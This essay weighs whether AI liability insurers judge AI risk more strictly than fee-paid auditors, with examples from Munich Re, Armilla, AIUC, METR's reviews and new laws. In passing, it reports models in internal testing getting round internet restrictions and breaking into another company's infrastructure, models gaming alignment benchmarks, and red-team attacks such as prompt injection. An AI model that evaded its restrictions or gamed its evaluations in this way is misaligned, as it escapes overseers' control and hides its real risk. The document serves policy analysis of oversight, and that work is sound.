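# Whether AI liability insurance can do what AI audits cannot

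## What an AI auditor and an AI insurer each stand to lose

AI liability insurance covers the cost of harm that a company's AI system does to other people. An AI audit is an outside examination of an AI system, or of the company behind it, against stated criteria. In both, an outsider judges how much damage the AI might do, and the company being examined normally chooses and pays that outsider. If the outsider underestimates the danger, an insurer has to pay the resulting claims, while an auditor keeps its fee. Some lawyers, insurers and policy writers infer that the insurer will assess the risk more rigorously, though a fair number of them sell insurance or certification themselves.

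### What the auditor sells

The auditor's customer is either a developer, which builds an AI model or agent, or a deployer, which uses it in its business. Their contract sets the fee, the criteria and how much the auditor may see, which varies enormously. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that most outside evaluations of frontier models (the most capable ones) have tested the model through an API, the interface that outside programs use to send it queries. The evaluators did not see the developer's live internal systems, where some of the worst incidents of 2026 began. During internal testing, for example, OpenAI's models got round restrictions on their internet access and broke into the infrastructure of another AI company, Hugging Face. An examiner who only queries a model from outside learns very little about such restrictions.

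An AI audit ends with a report or certificate that customers and regulators may rely on. If it proves wrong, the auditor may lose reputation, future contracts and any licence it holds, and someone who relied on it may sue. None of these losses is automatic, and only a successful lawsuit would make the auditor's loss depend on the size of the harm.

### What the insurer sells

An insurer sells a promise to pay, and an underwriter first decides whether to cover the company, on what conditions and at what price. A retailer whose chatbot answers customers might pay $100,000 a year as its premium, the price of the policy (all figures here are invented). The deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder bears before the insurer pays, say the first $250,000 of a settlement with customers the chatbot misled. The policy limit is the most the insurer will pay. If the limit is $5 million above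 the deductible and a court awards $8 million, the insurer pays $5 million and the retailer pays the other $3 million. An exclusion removes a kind of loss from the policy, so the retailer might be covered for false refund promises but not for a chatbot that leaks card numbers.

All of that describes liability insurance, which pays what the policyholder owes to others. Performance insurance instead pays when a system misses an agreed target, and nobody has to sue. For example, if a vendor guarantees that its software will catch 95% of fraudulent payments and it catches 88%, the insurer covers the compensation the vendor promised. Munich Re has sold such cover since 2018. The argument about insurers and auditors is mostly about liability cover, because the harms that worry people fall on outsiders who never agreed a target with anyone.

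An insurer that underestimates the chance of a claim loses money on average. Suppose the underwriter puts the yearly chance of a claim that uses up the retailer's whole $5 million limit at 2%. The expected cost is 0.02 × $5 million, or $100,000, and the insurer charges a premium that just covers this, before expenses. If the true chance is 6%, the expected cost is $300,000 and the insurer loses an average of $200,000 a year. An auditor who made the same mistake about the same chatbot would lose nothing in 94 years out of 100, and neither would an insurer with only this policy, because no claim would arrive in those years. But an insurer with a thousand such customers would see about 60 claims in a year instead of the 20 it expected, so it would discover the mistake quickly.

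Insurance also distorts behaviour. Moral hazard is the weaker incentive to take care when someone else will pay for the loss. The retailer, once insured, might stop paying staff to check the chatbot's replies. Adverse selection occurs when the riskiest customers want insurance most and the insurer cannot tell them from the safer ones. An insurer that charges the same premium for well-tested and untested AI agents will end up insuring many untested ones. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Cristian Trout (2026) writes that insurers address both problems by making adherence to a safety standard a condition of cover, charging safer customers less, auditing or monitoring policyholders, and refusing claims from those who broke the terms. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up, although the research predates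 the job.

A company is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages a court could award. The threat of damages is then a weak deterrent. An AI start-up with $50 million in assets would lose no more from a $2 billion judgment over a hospital shutdown than from a $50 million one. An insurer with more capital can lose more from the larger judgment, up to the policy limit.

Insurers can use audits too, so the two arrangements overlap. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) is a blueprint for an AI insurance market by authors from AIUC, insurers, AI developers and universities. It advises insurers to use a customer's existing audit report to speed up underwriting, which is only worth doing if the audit was good.

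### The trouble with a fee

The law professor Gabriel Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, criticises independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to certify AI systems or developers against outcomes the government sets. Weil expects competition among IVOs to weaken technical standards, while supporters expect it to produce better standards than a legislature could write. He argues that an IVO has a reason to grade gently because it depends on repeat business from the developers it clears, and that developers can shop around for a lenient one.

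Credit rating is the precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, issuers chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities. An agency that graded strictly risked losing the work to a competitor, and the arrangement became notorious after the crash. Weil thinks the pressure on an IVO would be worse where a pass also protects the developer from lawsuits. A developer with that protection gains by doing whatever earns the pass, rather than by reducing risk in every way that is worth the cost.

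Weil's evidence is the analogy itself. Licensing of AI verifiers has hardly begun, so there is no record of leniency yet. Weil also concedes that fee-paid testing can work. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test electrical goods, and people still trust its mark. The explanation offered is that the people who buy a toaster are mostly the people it might burn, so they want honest tests and manufacturers have to supply them. With frontier AI, much of the harm would fall on third parties, such as a company attacked by a rogue model it never bought. If that is right, a fee from the company being tested corrupts the test only when its customers care little about the result.

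Licensing is the usual remedy, since a government can revoke the licence of an IVO that grades too easily. Weil replies that spotting lenient grades takes a public body with the expertise and independence to second-guess technical judgments, and that a government with such a body would have little reason to outsource the work. This slightly overstates the problem, because a licensing office could check a sample of certificates, or review the ones that preceded an accident, with some experts but far fewer than it would need to examine every developer. Meanwhile, nobody vets most of the firms in the market. Trout and colleagues, who want accreditation programmes for outside auditors, report that the United Kingdom has over 500 firms selling AI assurance and that few if any are accredited.

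### Who picks the auditor under current rules

AI companies mostly choose and pay their own auditors. For example, Illinois's SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues quote, requires large frontier developers to "annually retain a third party" for an independent audit of their compliance with its rules.

Connecticut has gone furthest with IVOs. Its Public Act 26-100, passed in spring 2026, creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, starting in July 2027. According to Weil, certification would help a company in court but not shield it entirely. California's SB 813, which failed in the 2026 session, would have gone beyond this by shielding developers from tort liability (the ordinary duty to compensate people one has harmed) if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state attorney general. Fathom, the nonprofit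 that turned the IVO idea into model legislation, had backed the bill.

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, as introduced in Congress in July 2026, would have required the largest frontier developers to retain licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) to audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. The news outlet Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), described a revised version that sets no binding federal safety standards. The bill had not become law by 4 December.

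The White House has set the nearest deadline. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, with January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Each company will hire its own auditor. The accord is nonbinding, according to the news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so nobody can enforce it in court.

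### A harsh review from a body that insures nothing

METR's work suggests that an assessor can be strict without having money at risk. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. In October 2026 it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), and it would not have owed anyone money if the review had been wrong. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning its models pursuing aims that nobody intended, was low. The reviewers' best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

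Something similar had happened in May, when METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that AI would automate research and development. METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate to establish it. One fault it listed was that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one.

METR is funded mainly by donations. It refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies and states that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Under that policy, Anthropic would have paid no fee for the October review. However, METR uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models, which has value and which the companies could withdraw.

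Jurkovic and colleagues had little access. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any of the text. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but a veto weakens the evidence even when unused, because outsiders cannot count the reviews that a developer has suppressed.

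The October review shows that an assessor can be blunt without having capital at stake. But METR was not issuing a certificate, and a fee-paid auditor that refuses to pass a client is in a more awkward position than a charity that agrees with the client's conclusion but criticises the reasoning. It is less clear whether METR would have been as blunt if a product launch had depended on its approval.

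SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, partly because METR is too close to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside. The essay also objects that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The last objection seems to me the strongest, because an evaluator that depends on a company's invitation does stand to lose future invitations.

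### Access, publication and a yardstick

Anthropic has since changed the terms. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the October review, it announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It also set out what it wants from evaluators, including that they hold no equity in the company they assess.

The first results appeared in November, and they show that deeper access can leave readers with more to take on trust. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive non-public data. They could share their highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other AI developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings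 depended on them. In the October review, the evaluators had seen little but published all of it.

Charnock and colleagues propose terms meant to keep both parties to such an arrangement honest. Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, and a developer that refused a request would have to give its reasons. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly and keep editorial control. The developer would have only a narrow right to redact, and could not remove a finding because it was unflattering. Serious concerns that stayed unresolved would go to the board, and to a government body if that failed. These terms would make a bad finding hard to hide, but they don't put the evaluator's money at risk, and a developer can avoid them by never signing up. A legal duty to hire an evaluator, like the one in Illinois, would help with that last problem,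 though the developer could still choose a lenient one.

Even independent auditors face a more basic obstacle. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not make structured, standard claims about safety that an outsider could confirm or refute. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game it. However strict auditors are, they have no definite standard by which to fail a company. Underwriters need the same missing measurements to charge safer developers less.

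## What AI insurance covers and how insurers test the systems

Most AI policies on sale do not need the measurements that Cotra finds missing, because each one insures a particular system doing a particular job. An underwriter can count how often a model misreads an invoice without knowing whether it would try to escape human control. Sellers include the German reinsurer Munich Re (a reinsurer insures other insurers), the Canadian start-up Armilla, and AIUC. Much of the detail here comes from their own web pages, which describe the policies but do not reproduce the contracts.

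### Munich Re pays for a missed target

Munich Re sells its performance insurance as aiSure. Vendors use it to back guarantees to their customers, and a company that runs a model itself can insure its own losses. Neither has to prove negligence, because the cover requires "no legal liability element", according to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The range also includes liability cover, for example against a lawsuit alleging that a hiring model discriminated.

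Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* gives the example of a regional bank that offers mortgages. The bank has always used human valuers, and its professional indemnity insurance protected it when a valuation came out too high. It now wants to value houses with a model it has built, but worries that the model will overvalue them. Munich Re reviews the model and insures it. If the model makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made, Munich Re pays the bank's loss.

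Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the model values a house at $500,000 and the bank lends $400,000. The borrower defaults, the house turns out to have been worth only $350,000 all along, and the bank loses $50,000 when it sells. Munich Re pays the $50,000 if a human valuer would have spotted the problem. If a valuer would also have said $500,000, perhaps because the fault was hidden under the floor, the bank bears the loss. A general fall in house prices after the loan would presumably not be covered either, since the bank was worried about the value on the day it signed. Munich Re's example doesn't explain how to establish what a human would have said about a house that no human valued, but a working contract needs some rule for this, such as paying valuers to check a sample.

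Before offering cover, Munich Re examines how the customer built the model and what could go wrong with it. The training data may have been unrepresentative, or conditions may have changed since, as when a valuation model trained before a property slump keeps overestimating prices. Munich Re then uses the model's past results to estimate how likely it is to underperform, and bases the premium on the model's quality and stability. A bank with thousands of completed sales can supply such a record, but the builder of a new AI agent usually can't. Munich Re describes no fixed retests once cover starts, but someone has to keep measuring the model's performance to provide a basis for claims.

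Munich Re backs aiSure with its own balance sheet. In February 2026 it also introduced a joint product with Mosaic, a specialist insurer. Mixides (2026), in *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*, reports that Mosaic underwrites and sells the product, which pays up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. Munich Re contributes its expertise from "the reinsurance side", which suggests that it carries part of the risk, though Mixides does not say how the risk is split. The product does not cover outages, data breaches or negligent deployment, which are left to a company's cyber insurance and its technology errors and omissions (E&O) policy. An E&O policy covers claims that a technology product or service was faulty.

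### Armilla pays when a system gets worse

Armilla started out evaluating and auditing other companies' models, then moved into insurance. It is a managing general agent (MGA), a firm that designs, prices and sells policies for insurers, which pay the claims. Its insurers operate at Lloyd's of London, a market in which syndicates of investors each take on a share of a risk. According to Lloyd's in *Armilla AI*, Armilla joined the market's accelerator programme for start-ups in 2023 and designed a product warranty and a liability policy during the programme.

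Armilla launched its liability policy in April 2025, with the Lloyd's insurer Chaucer among the underwriters (Armilla, 2025). The policy pays legal costs and damages when a customer or other third party sues over harm from an AI tool that underperformed. *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors* (2025), a *Financial Times* report republished by Armilla, explains that the insurer pays only if it judges that the tool performed worse than initially expected, so a mistake alone is not enough. Armilla's example is a chatbot that initially gave correct information 95% of the time but later did so only 85% of the time.

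If that chatbot answers 10,000 questions a month, a fall in accuracy from 95% to 85% raises its wrong answers from 500 to 1,500, and the policy could pay for a lawsuit over one of them. But a chatbot that stays at 95% still gives 500 wrong answers a month, and a company sued over one of those would apparently get nothing, however large the damages. In 2024, a tribunal ordered Air Canada to honour a discount that its chatbot had made up. Armilla said its policy would have covered the loss if the chatbot had performed worse than expected, but a single invented discount isn't enough to show whether it had.

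Armilla therefore uses the first assessment both to decide whether to offer cover and to set the level below which performance has to fall for the cover to apply. Its chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, said the company gets comfortable with a model's "probability of degradation" before insuring it. Tom Graham of Chaucer said his firm would turn away systems it judged too prone to breakdown. After a lawsuit, somebody has to measure the system again, because the original score alone can't show a decline.

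By March 2026 Armilla had raised its limit to $25 million per organisation. FF News' *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd’s-Backed Coverage to $25M* (2026) lists a much wider range of losses, including wrong decisions by AI agents, private data leaked through a model's answers, damage to other people's property, and fines under AI laws where insurers may legally pay them. It also lists hallucinations, inaccuracies and "measurable underperformance", so an ordinary mistake may now be covered, depending on the contract. Each policy comes with a certification of the AI system and a risk report, so Armilla's customers are still buying something close to an audit along with the insurance.

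### AIUC certifies first and insures afterwards

AIUC, which launched in July 2025, offers a standard, a certificate and insurance. Its investors include Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. Two of its founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, were respectively an early Anthropic employee and METR's chief operating officer, according to *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025). The company says its policies cover up to $50 million in losses, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. That is twice Armilla's limit. By September 2026, AIUC had raised $40 million from investors, according to *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026).

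The standard, AIUC-1, sets more than 50 controls for AI agents, covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and harm to society. Some require a document, such as a plan for what to do when the agent causes harm. Others require a technical safeguard, such as a filter that catches answers with no basis in the source material. AIUC's founders described how they update the standard in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a November 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose host had invested in AIUC. They take suggestions for changes every quarter from certified companies, researchers and corporate security staff, so two certificates issued a year apart may be based on different requirements.

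Schellman, a compliance and accounting firm, became the first authorised auditor for AIUC-1 in February (Schellman, 2026). The steps below follow its *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), which says they usually take four to eight weeks.

1. The company chooses which of its agents to certify.
2. AIUC compares the company's policies and safeguards with the standard, and helps it fill the gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the agent with thousands of scenarios based on real incidents. It tries to make the agent invent facts, leak data, misuse its tools or obey prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads.
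4. Schellman collects and assesses the evidence and writes a report, and AIUC issues the certificate.

The certificate lasts a year, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. Schellman is no longer the only auditor. BSI, the British standards body, audits operational controls for AIUC-1, and the accounting firm Sensiba has provisional accreditation. Sensiba says the auditor has to review production code, configuration and logs. That is far more than an evaluator sees through an API. But most of these customers build applications on somebody else's model, and the application's code reveals little about that model.

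Kvist said some kinds of attack succeed up to 25% of the time in the first round, and the rate often drops by 90% after fixes, which would bring 25% down to 2.5%. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, raised a good objection based on research by Nicholas Carlini and others. Defences tuned to a fixed list of attacks stop those attacks, but human attackers who could adapt got past essentially every defence in the study. Kvist replied that AIUC adds new attacks each quarter and that deciding when to stop testing is a judgment call. Dattani said insurers can also use the results in their pricing models, since they can use failed tests to estimate how often a data leak might happen and already know roughly what a leak costs.

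ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, was the first company to complete the process and get a policy. ElevenLabs (2026) announced the insurance on 11 February, after 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. It says companies can now insure against losses such as those caused by an agent giving a customer incorrect information. It does not give the policy limit or name the insurers, calling them only "leading insurers". A business that builds its own agent on the platform needs its own certificate, though ElevenLabs says its built-in safeguards get such an agent up to 75% of the way to certification.

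In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser identifies weaknesses in the certification. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what to submit and which tools and data flows to include. The vendor also chooses its auditor from firms that AIUC accredits. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so Zeltser advises buyers to also ask for the latest quarterly results.

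### Who pays if AIUC is wrong

The company that builds the agent pays a yearly certification fee of five or six figures, so AIUC earns this part of its income the same way any fee-paid auditor does. The insurance premium is an additional charge.

AIUC's exposure to a bad policy is indirect. Dattani said in the interview that AIUC would become an MGA and that insurers would pay it according to the profit they made on its policies. If an agent that AIUC certified caused a $30 million loss within the policy's limit, the insurers, not AIUC, would pay the $30 million. AIUC would earn much less from the insurance, or nothing, though its certification fees are separate income. Kvist expects that after large losses insurers would refuse to work with AIUC and it would go out of business.

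It is also unclear which insurers would pay a claim, because AIUC did not disclose its insurance partners at launch. Dattani described them only as some of the most established insurers in the world. Testudo, another firm that sells AI liability cover through Lloyd's, names Apollo, Atrium and QBE as its backers, according to Coverager's *Testudo expands AI liability capacity with Atrium and QBE*. Testudo's customers can therefore look up the finances of the insurers that back their cover, though the limit is only $9.25 million.

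### Most insurers have AI risk they never tested

Trout and colleagues judge that the vast majority of the risk from AI agents sits in existing cyber, professional and general liability policies rather than in specialist ones. This is known as silent cover, because the policies neither name AI losses nor exclude them. An insurer may therefore have to pay for the failure of an AI system that it never examined or charged a premium to cover. They cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The surveys used different questions and respondents, so the gap between their results only suggests that underwriters overestimate how well policyholders manage AI risk.

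Many insurers are responding by excluding AI. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms behind most US general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three of them:

| ISO form | What it removes when the loss arises out of generative AI |
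|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under the cover for products already sold and work already finished |

If a retailer's chatbot told a customer to mix bleach with ammonia, CG 40 47 would exclude the resulting injuries from cover. If the chatbot falsely called a customer a thief, either CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 would exclude the claim. A false refund promise usually falls outside general liability even without these exclusions, because it causes no injury or property damage, so the retailer would look to E&O cover instead.

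Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over how far generative AI exclusions reach. One definition Lyons quotes covers any machine-learning model that can create "content or responses". If an engineer asks a chatbot for help designing a ladder and the ladder later collapses under a customer, the insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, while the manufacturer could argue that a weak hinge caused it. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted an even broader exclusion, for "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Read literally, it lets an insurer refuse a claim because the person suing says AI was involved, even if it wasn't.

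The ISO exclusions apply only when an insurer adopts them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed by Jergler, has seen more and more insurers file with state regulators for permission to use them, and she expects adoption to follow soon. A filing allows an insurer to add the exclusions but doesn't require it to, so the filings are better evidence of what insurers intend than of how many businesses have lost coverage.

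Even a policy that covers AI may pay very little for AI losses. A broker at Lockton told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that a general technology policy with a $5 million limit might cap AI losses at $25,000. A cap that low would barely cover a lawyer's fees. Lockton sells Armilla's policies, however, so it gains when customers find their existing cover inadequate.

Some insurers, however, are adding explicit AI cover. McGee (2026), in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage*, reports that CFC added it to its intellectual property policy in September 2026, following a similar move by Beazley. Lyons compares this period to the one about twenty years ago when insurers found that ordinary policies were paying for hacking and data breaches. They excluded those losses and then built a booming market in separate cyber insurance. Businesses seem to want an AI equivalent. Trout and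 colleagues cite a survey in which over 90% of business leaders wanted insurance tailored to frontier AI. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four policy measures to support AI insurance rather than leaving the outcome to the market.

A company can currently hold several policies and still not know which one covers an AI-related loss. Snape (2026) reports in *Does AI need its own insurance market?* that dedicated AI policies are becoming more common, but much of the exposure is still spread across cyber, errors and omissions (E&O), directors' and officers', and traditional casualty insurance.

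## Does having to pay claims make an insurer a stricter assessor?

Weil thinks having to pay claims does make an insurer a stricter assessor, as long as the insurer can afford the loss. An insurer loses money on claims if it prices a developer's risk too low and loses the customer if it prices the risk too high, so it makes money by getting the risk right. Its capital also stays exposed for as long as the policy runs, which gives it a reason to keep monitoring the developer and to make further cover depend on the developer fixing the problems it finds.

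Weil would therefore give insurers the role that others want to give to IVOs. He argues that this would lose no expertise, because an insurer could hire the same specialists. It could also pay an independent firm to do the evaluation, and that firm would answer to a client that loses money if the evaluation is wrong. The government's job would be easier too, because it would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers were solvent, without having to judge whether a model is safe.

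Trout and AIUC's founders, Dattani and Kvist, make a similar case in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. They write that small AI vendors need insurance to win business contracts, so these vendors will adopt the safeguards that insurers require. Trout was consulting for AIUC at the time, so all three had a commercial interest in the argument. Weil doesn't sell insurance, but he co-wrote AIUC's blueprint, as did Bri Treece of Fathom, the main promoter of IVOs.

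The argument depends on four conditions, any of which can fail. Harm has to lead to a claim that the insurer pays, the insurer has to respond by examining its customers, the examination has to make them more careful, and the public has to benefit from what the insurer learns.

### From harm to a claim

People harmed by AI often can't win a lawsuit. According to The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, many tort scholars think AI decisions are so opaque that it will ordinarily be infeasible to prove negligence or a product defect. Allen, writing for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, finds the law unsettled in Europe too. A British claimant generally has to prove negligence, but nobody has established what a careful AI company does. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025.

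Contracts limit other claims. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and Allen reports that Anthropic and other model vendors have comparable terms. If a law firm pays $200,000 a year for a model and loses $5 million through the model's mistakes, it can recover at most $200,000 from the vendor. The vendor's insurer therefore has no reason to worry about the other $4.8 million, which falls on the law firm or its insurer, and that insurer probably can't inspect the model. Copyright claims are an exception, because several vendors promise to cover them. The caps also don't bind people who never signed the contract, so a developer can still face large claims from outsiders, the group that most concerns Weil.

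Insurers may not pay even when a claim against an AI company succeeds. Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own balance sheet. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims over social media addiction. But the law professors Catherine Sharkey and Kenneth Abraham, cited by Allen, point out that existing policies are already paying some AI claims. Shostack + Friends Blog's *AI Insurance Won't Save You* is therefore probably too gloomy in predicting that no customer of AI insurance will ever see a payout. Allen also quotes an estimate that consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits against US businesses in 2025, up 140% in a year.

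More seriously, an insurer can reduce claims without reducing harm. Trout says cyber insurers have sometimes supplied lawyers who stopped forensic investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. This made the company less likely to lose a lawsuit but also less able to prevent the next attack. Trout proposes requiring disclosure and making developers liable for certain catastrophes whether or not they were negligent, so that hiding evidence saves less money. He cites workers' compensation as a precedent. After US laws made employers clearly liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945.

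### When a test is worth its cost

An insurer that expects to pay claims may still find it cheaper not to test the deployments it covers. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that it sells a policy with a $10 million limit and assumes a 2% yearly chance of a loss that uses up the limit. It charges the expected cost, $200,000. For $50,000 it could run a test that reveals deployments whose true chance is 6% and whose expected cost is therefore $600,000. Each time it finds one, it avoids an average loss of $400,000 by raising the price or refusing the customer.

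If one applicant in four is this risky, testing everyone gains the insurer an average of $100,000 per applicant, twice the test's $50,000 cost. If only one in ten is, the average gain is $40,000 and the insurer does better by not testing. The break-even point is one in eight. An auditor on a fixed fee gains nothing from finding the fault in any of these cases, so having to pay claims gives the insurer an extra reason to test, but only when the average gain exceeds the cost of the test.

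The public would often want more tests than that. Suppose a failure would do $50 million of harm to outsiders, and one deployment in ten is risky. Ten tests cost $500,000 and find one deployment whose extra 4% chance of failure amounts to $2 million of expected harm a year. Finding it is clearly worth $500,000 if somebody can fix it. But the insurer would save only $400,000, because it never pays more than its $10 million limit. With a $1 million limit it would save $40,000, which is less than the price of one test.

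Competition can encourage or discourage testing, depending on how many applicants are risky. If one in four is risky, an insurer that skips the tests and charges everyone the average cost charges $300,000. A rival that tests everyone and accepts only the safe applicants needs to charge about $267,000, including the cost of the tests, so it wins the safe customers. If one in ten is risky, the average cost falls to $240,000 but the rival needs about $256,000, so the insurer that skips the tests wins them instead.

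In practice, insurers seem to examine policies most closely when the limits are high. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports from conversations with industry insiders that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention. Armilla's and AIUC's limits are well below that. When a risk is new, Trout says, insurers prefer to sell limited cover without much analysis and wait to learn the right price from claims. They may undercharge at first to win customers and collect data faster. Insurers can also exclude AI altogether, which leaves them nothing to assess. Allen reports that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for such exclusions.

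Armilla and AIUC test AI systems even though their coverage limits are fairly low. AIUC charges a separate certification fee, which changes the insurer's incentive to test. If the applicant in the example pays the $50,000, the insurer benefits from every risky deployment the test finds, however rare such deployments are. But the fee also brings back the auditor's conflict of interest.

Developers can also shop around for a lenient insurer, just as they can for a lenient auditor. A developer that collects five quotes and takes the cheapest will tend to pick the insurer that most underestimates the risk. Weil rightly answers that this insurer will lose money, but it may take years to find out if the losses are rare or slow to appear. Trout notes that scholars suspect underwriters of slow-to-appear losses sometimes underprice policies to win business and leave their successors to deal with the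 claims.

### Whether insured companies take more care

Insurance makes customers less careful, an effect known as moral hazard. Trout says that insurance has a "net regulatory effect" when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this moral hazard. Suppose a developer would spend $10 million a year on safety if it had to bear the full cost of any harm, but spends only $6 million because it could never pay for a catastrophe and is racing its competitors. Once insured, it cuts this to $4 million. If the insurer's requirements then raise its spending to $8 million, insurance has had a net regulatory effect. If they raise it to only $5 million, the public would have been safer without the policy.

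If a developer already spent the right amount on safety, an insurer would have nothing to improve. Trout therefore first looks for reasons companies might take too little care, and finds several in frontier AI. The developers couldn't pay for the worst accidents. They are racing for market share, they underinvest in safety research that competitors can copy, and their founders tend to be overconfident.

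Trout expects insurers to be most effective at correcting problems when they have a few large customers and high coverage limits, and when liability law is clear and strict. Specialist insurers do better than general ones, and mutuals, which their policyholders own, have the best record. It also helps if an insurer has few competitors, because a rival could otherwise offer a lower premium to a customer the insurer had paid to make safer.

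This last point comes from Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, law professors who set out their doubts about regulation by insurance in 2022. Trout reports that sceptics like them have documented insurers underpricing risks to gain market share, failing to cooperate with one another, or encouraging policyholders to tick boxes and hide information. They do accept that specialist insurers can be good at reducing losses. Abraham has since written a more optimistic essay with Sharkey, *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, in which they predict that worries about whether AI can be insured will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. The two positions are compatible, because a market can pay claims reliably without making anybody safer.

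The studies Trout collects have mixed results. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes seems to have made companies less careful, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to have made them more careful. American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer, though they were already safer than average. Another study found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance.

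Trout's framework implies that the AI insurance on sale today will do little for safety. According to the framework, insurers have the most scope to improve safety where accidents are catastrophic and hurt outsiders, and the least where accidents are small and hurt the customer, such as when someone follows a chatbot's bad advice. Customers already avoid products that serve them badly. Current policies, including those of Trout's own employer, mostly cover these smaller accidents.

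### Electricity, cars and anaesthetics

Supporters of insurance can point to UL, which began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when faulty wiring burned down buildings. Weil argues that UL earned its authority in the decades when it answered to those insurers. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, and it still seems to do good work. In 1996 UL introduced a standard for a device that cuts off the power when it detects dangerous sparking, and the US electrical code required the device from 1999. Trout and colleagues report that home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. So UL is evidence that insurers can create a good tester, but also that the tester can eventually do good work without their money.

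Car insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, and it publishes ratings of how well cars protect people in a crash. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover is 27% lower in vehicles from the 2010 to 2016 model years than in those from 1995 to 1999. Trout and colleagues attribute much of the reduction to design changes that the ratings prompted.

Anaesthesia improved even more. After premiums rose in the 1970s, malpractice insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists pooled their confidential claims records to find out what was going wrong. They turned the results into recommended practices, and doctors who adopted them got 15–25% off their premiums. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 by the 1990s. Equipment and training would have improved somewhat anyway, so the insurers can't take credit for the whole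 drop.

In all three cases, insurers studied the hazard together through a shared body. That is good evidence for funding safety research, but it doesn't show that a single insurer will examine an applicant more strictly than an auditor would. Trout and colleagues want insurers to set up or support something like the IIHS for AI, but expect competition to get in the way because insurers like to keep data on a new risk to themselves.

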